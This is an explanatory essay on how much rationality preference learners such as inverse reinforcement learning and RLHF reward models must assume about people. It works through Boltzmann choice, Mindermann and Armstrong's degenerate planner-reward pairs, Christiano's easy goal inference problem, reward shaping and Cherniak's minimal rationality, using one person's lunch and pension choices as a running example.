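# How much rationality a preference learner must assume about people

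## Inferring preferences from choices, and the assumption it needs

Preference learning is the inference of what a person wants from what that person does or says. Economists use the term revealed preference when they infer wants from purchases. In artificial intelligence, robots learn tasks by watching people do them, recommender systems learn tastes from clicks, and developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Such a system, called a preference learner, observes only choices, demonstrations, comparisons or statements, so it needs some assumption about how wants produce them. Any set of wants fits the behaviour if the system assumes too little, but if it assumes people are more rational than they are, it treats their mistakes as what they wanted.

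At lunch, Ruth quickly picks soup over salad, both of which she has eaten many times. That afternoon, her new employer asks her to choose a pension fund from a list of forty. She reads the first page, recognises a name and ticks it. If that fund charges 1.5% a year, a nearly identical one charges 0.2%, and both earn 5% a year before charges, money she leaves in her fund for forty years will end up worth about 40% less than it would have been in the cheaper one. Most people would say that her lunch choice is evidence about her tastes, but that her pension choice is no evidence that she likes high charges. A preference learner has a record of both choices and needs a reason to treat them differently.

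### Reward functions, policies and planners

The learner tries to recover a reward function, which assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person, such as 5 for soup and 3 for salad. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so they would describe Ruth's preferences equally well if we added 100 to all of them or doubled them all.

A policy specifies what a person would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. Ruth's policy includes what she would order if the soup cost twice as much, and which fund she would tick if the list were in reverse order.

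The planner is the process, errors included, that turns a reward function into a policy. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p, with p(R) = π, where R is the reward function and π is the policy. In Ruth's case, R represents what she wants, and p includes her arithmetic, her patience and her habit of stopping at the first familiar name.

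The learner sees part of π and has to infer R without knowing p, so a choice on its own is no evidence of what someone prefers. Suppose Ruth orders soup rather than salad. If her planner picks the item she values most, she prefers soup. If it picks whatever the menu lists first, her order carries no information about her tastes. If it picks the item she values least, which is strange but still yields a definite policy, she prefers salad.

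Researchers call the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a reward function to a policy. In its Bayesian form the learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action given that reward function:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(action 1 | R) × P(action 2 | R) × …

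The factors after the prior depend on the planner, because the probability of an action given a want depends on how people act on their wants. It also depends on what the person believes. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with faulty models of people, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge will infer that this person knew the café was closed and wanted a walk.

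### Five assumptions, from strongest to weakest

Designers can credit people with more or less rationality. From most to least, the main options are:

- The person always picks the best option.
- The person picks better options more often, and errs less as the gap in value grows.
- The person departs from the best option in ways the designer can write down beforehand.
- The person picks the better option when the decision is easy, and may do anything otherwise.
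- The designer assumes nothing.

The assumptions are ordered by how rational the person is assumed to be, not by how much the designer has to know. The designer needs to know a good deal of psychology to specify a bias in advance, but none to assume perfect rationality.

The field started by assuming that people choose perfectly. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, describes the simplest approach as assuming that people share one goal and achieve it optimally. The obvious problem is that they don't. Applied to Ruth's afternoon, this assumption implies that she likes paying charges. It also fails to account for trivial inconsistencies. If Ruth orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday from the same menu, with nothing else changed, the only reward function that fits both choices is one that values the two dishes exactly equally.

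### Noisy rationality

The usual repair is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann choice, after a distribution in statistical physics. For two options A and B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (value of A − value of B)))

P(A) is the probability that the person picks A. The number b, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choice follows value. With b = 1, if soup is worth 5 to Ruth and salad 3, she orders soup 88% of the time. If soup is worth only 0.2 more than salad, she orders it 55% of the time. At b = 0 she chooses at random whatever the values are, and as b grows without limit she becomes the perfect chooser again. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the formula by arguing that, although it misses many nuances of human decisions, it captures the fact that people err more when two options are close in value and so harder to compare.

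The learner can also use the formula to infer the gap from Ruth's choices. The gap equals ln(P/(1 − P))/b, so if b = 1, ordering soup at 88 of a hundred lunches implies a gap of about 2. The learner can measure the strength of her preference only because she makes errors. If she chose perfectly, she would always order soup, whether she preferred it strongly or slightly, and the learner could only rank her options.

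Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved a similar result for people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They first assumed only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best available action shrinks to zero over time. A preference learner can then track which action is best, but no method can guarantee recovering the values behind it. Under the stronger assumption that the viewer's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, they proved a guarantee about the values themselves for a simple method that counts how often the viewer has taken each action.

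There is a catch in the units. Doubling b and halving every value predicts exactly the same choices, so the designer has to fix one or the other by decision. In practice designers mostly fix b. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on training language models, reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is the formula above with b set to 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add that developers typically keep b constant across all the people who give feedback and all the comparisons they make, as though everyone were equally reliable about everything. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot training in question.)

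A constant b might be tolerable if mistakes were random, but many are not. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable. Under the Boltzmann formula with any b above zero, the learner gives the higher value to whichever answer the majority picks, and more answers only increase its confidence. Horter and colleagues address this by lowering b for judgments that a language model flags as probably biased, so that those judgments count for less.

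Ruth's pension form raises the same difficulty. With many options, the formula makes the probability of each proportional to exp(b × value). If one fund beats each of the other thirty-nine by 2, then at b = 1 Ruth picks it only 16% of the time, so the formula predicts many errors on a long list. But it spreads those errors evenly over funds of equal value, whereas Ruth erred by choosing the fund whose name she knew. A learner with data on a thousand people who chose as Ruth did would conclude that they value familiar names.

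### Known biases, and no assumption at all

If people's errors have a pattern, the designer can try to build that pattern into the planner. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing earns her an unknown reward, and the reward falls very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person in her position would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day, as people do.

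Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference on the same record with two different planners. The first allowed only random noise. After six days of waiting, the inferred probability that Alice did not care about the task was close to 1. When she then finished it, the probability returned roughly to its starting value, because only heavy noise could explain the whole sequence, and heavy noise makes behaviour uninformative. The second planner also allowed hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs and rewards outsized weight, and with it the probability that she did not care never became high. This is one toy example with a bias chosen to fit it, but in it the conclusion about what Alice wanted depended on the planner.

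The weakness of this approach, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that a learner given every bias psychologists have catalogued will still go wrong on the ones they have missed. Shah's project, the subject of Filan's interview, aimed to have the system learn people's biases and goals together. That moves towards the bottom of the ranking, where the designer assumes nothing about the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that, with no such assumptions, every possible reward function fits the behaviour equally well.

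### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that even unlimited data would not remove these difficulties. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, given as a lookup table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still wide open.

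Ruth's table would list the expensive fund she ticked, along with the funds she would have ticked if the list had been in another order or if she had spent an hour with an adviser. These choices conflict, and the table doesn't identify which of them, if any, are mistakes. More observation cannot help, because the learner can already predict everything she will do.

The usual standard in machine learning, that a more accurate model is a better one, does not solve this problem either. A perfectly accurate model of Ruth would choose the expensive fund, just as she does. Such imitation is enough for many purposes, but a pension adviser should choose better than she does. To do that by her own standards, the learner needs a model of her mistakes, which specifies the parts of her policy to discard. Christiano called this error model "the main affair."

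He doubted that anyone could write such a model. Human decisions result from tangled processes that evolution tuned for reproduction, and describing how those decisions depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals seemed to him no easier than describing human behaviour completely. He thought progress in cognitive science might supply the answer, but was more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

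This part of the argument is an unproven judgment about difficulty, and it is open to dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that resource rationality will help. This is the theory that many apparent errors come from people making sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A single principle would then generate the errors, replacing an endless list of them. They claim only that this may narrow the possible planners enough for inference to work.

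Christiano conceded that in sufficiently narrow domains, people behave approximately rationally, a simple error model is approximately right, and goal inference works. Driving from one place to another is narrow enough, but designing a city, running a company and setting policy are not, because their consequences are so wide-ranging.

### The easy-choice assumption

Ruth's day suggests a finer distinction than the one in Christiano's concession, between individual decisions rather than whole domains. The easy-choice assumption is that a choice shows what a person prefers when, and only when, the decision is easy for them. This is appealing because a learner that ignores hard decisions needs almost no model of how people make mistakes.

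Versions of this idea appear in both AI alignment and welfare economics. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that learns a reward function by asking a person questions, which it chooses partly by how easily the person can answer them. Welfare economists have proposed rules for excluding choices that reflect confusion before judging how well off someone is.

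Spelled out, the assumption contains four premises:

1. A learner can recognise an easy decision without already knowing what the person prefers.
2. People choose what they prefer when the decision is easy.
3. What easy choices show extends to hard decisions.
4. Hard choices carry no usable evidence.

It is hard for the learner to recognise which decisions are easy. Under the Boltzmann formula, an easy decision is one with a large gap in value between the options, but that gap is what the learner is trying to find out. The pension form also shows that a decision can be hard despite a large gap, since the difference between the two funds was enormous. The learner therefore needs some observable sign of difficulty. Horter and colleagues mention earlier work that estimated difficulty from clicks and time spent, which at least does not require knowing the gap in advance.

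The claim that people choose what they prefer on easy decisions is what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, meaning one that behaviour alone cannot confirm. To count Ruth's errors at lunch, an observer would first have to know what she wanted to eat. The claim is also false if it means that people always choose what they prefer, since anyone can misread a menu. To make it usable, someone has to weaken it to "almost always" and specify how often that is.

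The assumption would be most useful for hard decisions, because people seldom need help with easy ones like choosing soup. If Ruth is offered two funds that are identical except that one charges 0.2% and the other 1.5%, she will take the cheaper one at once. A learner could apply that preference to the list of forty funds and pick better than she did. This works if the hard decision can be broken down into easy ones. It is much less clear what to carry over to a choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. A person may have no settled preference between these that a learner could infer from easy choices.

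The last premise, that hard choices are worthless as evidence, is the most extreme of the four. It is most plausible when people cannot tell two options apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people who cannot detect differences below a certain threshold. It finds that forcing them to choose in such cases produces errors, which a learner could avoid by letting them answer that they cannot compare the options. Lambert notes that the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena let people choose a tie, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of the chatbot Claude made them favor one option.

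Above that limit, the Boltzmann formula implies that a choice is stronger evidence when the gap between the options is larger. Suppose a learner knows the size of the gap between two options and wants to know only which one Ruth prefers. With b = 1, one choice across a gap of 2 carries on average as much evidence as about 76 choices across a gap of 0.2. Close choices are therefore weak evidence individually, but a company with millions of them would lose useful evidence by deleting them, provided the errors are random.

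Resource rationality conflicts more strongly with the easy-choice assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it a merit of their approach that it gives more weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation, and people deliberate longest over choices they find hard. If Ruth had spent a weekend comparing the forty funds in a spreadsheet, a learner using their approach would have given her choice extra weight, while one using the easy-choice assumption would have discarded it.

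## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A learner that assumes nothing about how people decide helps show what the easy-choice assumption contributes. Mindermann and Armstrong give such a learner a person's complete policy, as in Christiano's easy version of the problem. They also give it an exact model of how the world responds to each action, and the fact that every reward lies between −1 and 1. The learner only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

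A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted R and decided by p would behave exactly as this person does. Inferring the person's reward function from their behaviour would be easy if only one pair were compatible, or if all the compatible pairs had similar reward functions.

### Every reward function fits every policy

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner outputs π when given R. One such planner, p, outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. If Ruth plans this way, she orders soup and ticks the familiar fund no matter what she wants, so her behaviour is compatible with her hating charges, loving them or caring only about the colour of the form.

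The second half of the theorem matters to anyone who fixes the planner by assumption. If that planner can produce the policy from at least one reward function, the learner will find a reward function that fits. So a wrong planner need not show up as a bad fit, because the learner may predict Ruth's behaviour perfectly while attributing the wrong wants to her.

The same gap appears in the Bayesian version. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners:

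P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without P(p), a prior over ways of deciding, the left-hand side has no value and the learner can't update on anything.

The usual measure of how badly a learner could serve someone in this state is regret, the difference between the best total reward available and the total the learner's policy achieves. Mindermann and Armstrong adopt a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

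The factor of one half comes from pairing a reward function with its negative. Suppose the chosen reward function has the largest possible difference in value, M, between its best and worst policies. If the learner's policy falls x short of the best under that function, it falls M − x short under the negated one, where the best and worst policies swap places. At least one of these shortfalls is M/2 or more. At a single lunch where one dish is worth 1 and the other −1, M is 2. A learner that always orders soup for Ruth risks a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever dish she likes. Without an assumption about her planner, no learner can guarantee a lower expected regret.

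One of the three conference reviewers of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper thought this part added little, since the unknown planner plays the same role as the corrupted signal in the earlier proof. The reviewer advised emphasising the other result, about simplicity.

### Degenerate pairs

Nobody would seriously propose that Ruth's wants have no effect on what she does. But Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that some of the silliest pairs of wants and decision rules are among the simplest, so the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data can't be relied on to rule them out.

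They construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate. A simplified version of Ruth's day has two situations with two actions each. At lunch she picks soup over salad, and on the pension form she picks the familiar fund over the cheap one.

- The indifferent planner outputs this policy whatever the reward function, and goes with a reward of zero for everything. On this account Ruth wants nothing.
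- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It goes with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to anything else, so she wanted all of it, charges included.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and goes with the negative of that reward function. Ruth wanted none of it and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

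Most people would accept a different pair, in which Ruth likes soup and low charges, chooses well at lunch, but picks the familiar name on the form. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function in this pair also leaves her behaviour unchanged, because the negated planner treats any reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite, or (−p)(R) = p(−R).

| Pair | Soup (chosen) | Salad | Familiar fund (chosen) | Cheap fund | What a learner maximising this reward would pick for Ruth |
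|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Soup, cheap fund |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Soup, familiar fund |
| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Salad, cheap fund |
| Sensible pair, both parts negated | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Salad, familiar fund |

All five pairs predict the same two choices, yet as advice they cover every combination of dish and fund.

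Observing behaviour cannot change the relative odds of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. No observation could change the relative odds of general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. That hardly matters, because an engineer could use either theory, but a machine that maximises one reward function will act quite differently from a machine that maximises the other. A comment under the post gives a less artificial example, in which someone drinks coffee every day and never tries heroin. The coffee is a lapse on one account, while on another the mistake is avoiding heroin, since the person would enjoy it and come to seek it out. Either account can fit everything the person does.

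### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

A program for any compatible pair of planner and reward function is nearly a program for the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, since each consists of the policy and a little extra code.

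To make "a little" precise, they list six basic operations:

1. Attach a zero reward function to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Run a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. Negate both members of a pair.
5. Turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always outputs it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it.

A short chain of these operations converts any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, produce the indifferent planner with zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy pair, and operation 4 then turns that into the anti-greedy pair. A programming language is c-reasonable if none of these three conversions, nor negation on its own, ever lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. Picking the largest number from a list takes a few lines in any ordinary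 language, and the other operations are about as easy, so c should be small.

If the simplest compatible pair needs a billion bits, converting it gives a degenerate pair that needs at most a billion plus c. The degenerate pair is therefore within c bits of the minimum.

Flipping both signs of the sensible pair adds at most c bits, and flipping them again restores the original, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. A simplicity prior therefore gives no systematic way to distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite.

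The obvious weak point in this argument is the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible description of Ruth, which would make the sensible pair the simplest by far. Such a language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, because converting that character into a degenerate pair would require writing out her whole policy. More importantly, its designer would already have to know what Ruth wants, so the normative assumption would still be there, built into the language.

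The size of c is a more serious problem. A reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong complained that they set no upper limit on c, and that the number of pairs counted as simple grows exponentially with it. The published version requires only that c seem "intuitively low enough". Even if c is only 10 bits, a simplicity prior could make the sensible pair about a thousand times as probable as its negative, or the reverse. The true difference in complexity between a pair and its negative is probably close to zero, though, because changing "pick the largest" to "pick the smallest" and reversing the signs in a table of numbers does not make a program longer.

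Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The greedy pair is slow because, for each of forty funds, it has to run Ruth's whole policy to check whether she would tick that one. A prior that also penalises running time would therefore penalise the greedy pair. But the indifferent planner avoids this penalty because it runs the policy only once, and Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that the greedy pair can avoid it too if the planner may read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, since each degenerate pair has one trivial member. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

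### The part that is a conjecture

These proofs establish that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. Mindermann and Armstrong offer only arguments for that second claim, which they label a conjecture. The reviewer who asked about c had also called the claim a strong assumption that the submitted draft did not justify, though the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

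One argument concerns how detailed human error is. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of a person has to imply the exact size of this effect for that person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong's post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* reduces the problem to one bidder in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The bidder values one kind at €40 and another at €30, and is prone to anchoring. A complete record of bids would show how much they change with an irrelevant number. To call that change a bias, a learner must also assume that hearing a large number doesn't make chocolate worth more to the bidder.

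Mindermann and Armstrong also point to how much human judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the sensible pair depends on who is judging and which arguments they have just heard, specifying it takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

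The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the sensible pair is complex. The policy is enormously complex too, and simplicity misleads the learner only if the sensible pair takes a longer program to write than the policy does. If people work by something like wants and a flawed planner, the shortest program for Ruth's policy might have that form. The degenerate pairs contain her policy, so they would be at least about as long, and the sensible pair could come first. The long history of failure doesn't settle the matter either. Physicists have not found a complete theory of physics, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide to one.

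Armstrong argues in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so a learner must get the rest from somewhere else. A commenter doubted this because describing people by what they want simplifies them and leaves out much of what they do. Even if Armstrong is right about the amount of information, it doesn't quite follow that the learner needs another source. Every program that outputs a policy, even the shortest, contains information that the policy leaves open, such as the order of the program's steps. Much depends on whether the shortest description of a person already includes the judgments that separate biases from preferences or whether they have to be added by hand, and nobody has shown either.

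Another reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong objected that they made strong claims about human behaviour without any data on humans. The theorems hold for every policy, so they don't require such data. The objection is reasonable against the conjecture, which is about people, but the result about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its exact opposite would be at most c bits more complex.

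### Evidence from inside the head

A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss this in an appendix, using a hand of poker as an example. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money, has worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, has judged from his manner that he holds the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call.

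If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the question. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But telling them apart this way relies on variable names such as "probability of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so someone has to decide which activity in Alice's brain represents an expectation and which represents a wish. There may also be nothing in the brain that corresponds neatly to a reward function, and "what Alice wants" may be a useful description that other people apply to her as a whole.

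Brain data would narrow the range of possible explanations, perhaps a great deal, but only with an assumption about how wants appear in the brain. Learning from what people say also requires an assumption. If Ruth admits that she ticked the fund without reading the list, most listeners will take it as strong evidence of a mistake. But to the learner, her remark is one more action in her policy, and the indifferent planner outputs it just as it outputs all her other actions. The remark becomes evidence of a mistake once the learner makes the reasonable normative assumption that what people say about their own mistakes is mostly true.

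### Ambiguities that remain when the planner is known

Knowing the planner wouldn't remove every ambiguity. Some ambiguities are a matter of units, as with the rationality parameter b, and others arise when actions have later consequences.

Suppose people are noisily rational, b is fixed, and a reward one step in the future counts for a known fraction β of a reward now. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out a theorem from economics and machine learning about this case. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping:

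R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and Φ assigns any number to each situation. Let β be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in a café and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function takes 9 points off walking to the café and adds 10 to whatever Ruth does there before she leaves. When she sets off, 10 points one step away are worth 9, so the changes cancel and she behaves as before.

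In the extreme case, the learner uses the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities as the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this trivial answer fits any noisily rational behaviour perfectly. If Ruth orders soup 88% of the time and salad the other 12%, soup scores −0.13 and salad −2.12, so the reward is just for doing what she tends to do.

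This does much less harm than the greedy pair, although it sounds similar. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that this stand-in gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, although the true reward function remains unknown. Shaping adds the same amount, Φ at the starting point, to every policy's total, so it can't change which policy is better, whereas negating a reward function reverses the whole ranking.

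Shaping starts to matter when the world changes. If the café closes and the same walk now ends in a park, the altered reward function still subtracts 9 points for the walk but never adds the 10. A learner using it may predict that Ruth will give up a walk she enjoys. Rawat and Rust describe two remedies. One is to watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which determines the reward function up to a constant. The other is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, and the model included its cost.

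Kang calls the assumption that one action's value is known a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They disagree less than it seems, because a wrong value for that action does no harm while the environment stays the same but can produce wrong predictions once it changes.

In practice these ambiguities are often tolerable. Rawat and Rust cite a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Travel is also the kind of narrow domain where Christiano expected goal inference to work. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proposes judging ambiguity by how much it worsens later decisions, rather than by whether the learner recovers the true reward. By that standard, shaping is often harmless, while flipping the reward's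 sign is close to the worst possible error.

Behaviour can also leave open what a person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that chooses treatments, always takes the option it expects to be best and knows the true effects of each treatment on its current patients. Observers see all of this, including how well each outcome scores, and try to predict which of two treatments the system would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered. They can conclude only that the system's estimate of the first treatment's advantage over the second lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it could choose either. The choice remains uncertain, even with perfect rationality and a known goal, because two different beliefs about how the disease works fit the same record.

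More varied observation can reduce these ambiguities, but not the ambiguity between planner and reward function, which remains even when the learner has the complete policy and so has already seen every environment.

### What the easy-choice assumption removes

We can use Mindermann and Armstrong's framework to work out exactly how far the easy-choice assumption helps. We assume that the learner has a reliable sign of whether a situation is easy or hard, and that Ruth never passes over something she prefers in an easy situation. To exclude shaping, we also assume that each choice has no effect on later ones. In this example, choosing lunch is easy and filling in the pension form is hard.

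The negated rewards are ruled out first. With both parts of the sensible pair negated, soup scores −1 and salad 0, so Ruth would be passing over a better dish in an easy situation. The anti-greedy pair fails for the same reason. In general, if a reward function strictly favours what she chose in even one easy situation, its negative is ruled out. One lunch is therefore enough to rule out the negated rewards, which no simplicity prior could do. Occasional slips make little difference. If people get one easy choice in a hundred wrong, independently, then each further choice that goes the expected way multiplies the odds against the negated reward by 99, and three such choices multiply them by nearly a million.

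The zero reward function is still possible under this assumption, because if soup and salad both score zero, Ruth passed over nothing better. The indifferent planner violates the assumption, since it would order soup even for a Ruth who preferred salad, but another planner can replace it. The new planner chooses the best option in easy situations, settles ties by doing whatever Ruth does, and copies her policy in hard situations. Given a reward of zero everywhere, it outputs her policy exactly.

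To exclude the zero reward, the assumption has to require that the option a person picks in an easy situation is strictly better than the others. But choosing between two identical tins of soup is also easy, and it reveals no preference. So the learner's sign of an easy decision would have to distinguish choices that are easy because the person has a clear favourite from those that are easy because the person doesn't care.

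The greedy pair is consistent with even the strict version. It scores soup 1 and salad 0, as required, and the familiar fund 1 and the cheap fund 0, which is allowed. Under the easy-choice assumption, Ruth's tick on the form is no evidence of what she prefers. But that doesn't show the tick was a mistake, so she may still have wanted everything she did.

More generally, any reward function that strictly favours Ruth's choices in the easy situations is compatible with her behaviour, whatever values it assigns in the hard ones. It can be paired with a planner that picks the best option in easy situations and copies her policy in hard ones. This is the one-line proof from the start of the section, confined to hard situations, and the half-maximal regret bound still applies to those situations. The learner has learned only that Ruth should have soup for lunch, and it could have got that right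 by copying her.

We still need a premise that links rewards across situations. This could be that the reward depends on the fund and not on the form. If Ruth also fills in an easy form that lists only the familiar fund and the cheap one, and she picks the cheap one, her choice shows that the cheap fund is worth more to her. By the premise, it is worth more on the long list too, so her tick there was a mistake. The greedy pair is now impossible, because its reward would have to be higher for the cheap fund than for the familiar one on the short form and lower on the long one.

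This works only because an easy choice contradicts a hard one. Ruth's complete policy includes what she would do with the short form, even if she never sees one, but a learner with an ordinary record of her life would have to ask her.

It is a normative assumption that an option has the same value to Ruth in different situations. Nothing she does could refute the idea that she values a fund more when it appears on a long list. That idea is absurd, and few people would object to a learner that ruled it out. But assuming the same value across situations would be a mistake for an umbrella, because its value to her depends on the weather.

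## Minimal rationality: the least an agent must get right to have preferences

Behaviour can't confirm that people choose what they prefer on easy decisions, but there may be another way to defend the idea. If Ruth never acted on some supposed want, even when it was easy to, it would be odd to say that she had it. Perhaps getting some things right is part of having preferences. A preference learner could then safely assume that much about anyone who has preferences to learn.

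The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that a creature must be somewhat rational to count as having beliefs and desires, but that its rationality can fall far short of perfection.

### Between perfect rationality and none

Cherniak starts from the fact that we predict each other rather well. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing risks her life on her judgment of what a driver sees, believes and wants. In one Sherlock Holmes story, to find a hidden photograph, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the owner runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes knew that she wanted to keep the photograph and that she believed fire would destroy it. He also had to assume that she would act on that desire and belief.

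On the simplest theory of belief that Cherniak considers, people believe whatever statements they would agree to, and they need not draw any conclusions from their beliefs or act on them. Ruth could then believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining and that she is standing below the dam. She could also want very much to live, yet stay where she is. So attributing these beliefs to her predicts only what she will say when asked.

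The opposite extreme is to require that people take every action that, by their own beliefs, would tend to satisfy their desires. They would then have to draw every inference that helps them find those actions, which no finite mind can do. For centuries, mathematicians who accepted the axioms of arithmetic wanted to know whether those axioms imply Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By this standard, their failure to find out would mean that they didn't really believe the axioms.

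People cannot even check all their beliefs for consistency. In his 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. With 138 logically independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and the computer could not check them all in twenty billion years. A person who seriously tried to meet the ideal would also be acting irrationally, because people nearly always have better uses for their time.

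Economists often defend perfect rationality as a harmless simplification, like the perfectly elastic particles in the theory of gases. Cherniak thinks that in many situations it is more like phlogiston, the substance chemists once wrongly believed was released in burning. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker 1994) takes up this dispute by separating simplifications that only change quantities, and can be reversed, from ones that can't. Ignoring a little carelessness in Ruth might be reversible, but crediting her with unlimited time and memory removes the reason she stopped at the first page of funds.

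Having rejected both extremes, Cherniak concludes that the condition we use must lie between them. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that seem appropriate by its own lights. From this he derives two narrower conditions:

- The agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would seem useful to it. A creature that spent its life deducing "p and p" from "p" would not qualify.
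- If inconsistencies arise among its beliefs, it eliminates some of them, but not necessarily all.

He also requires "negative rationality", which limits how many inappropriate things the agent may do. Without this limit, a creature acting at random would eventually do something appropriate to any wants we attributed to it.

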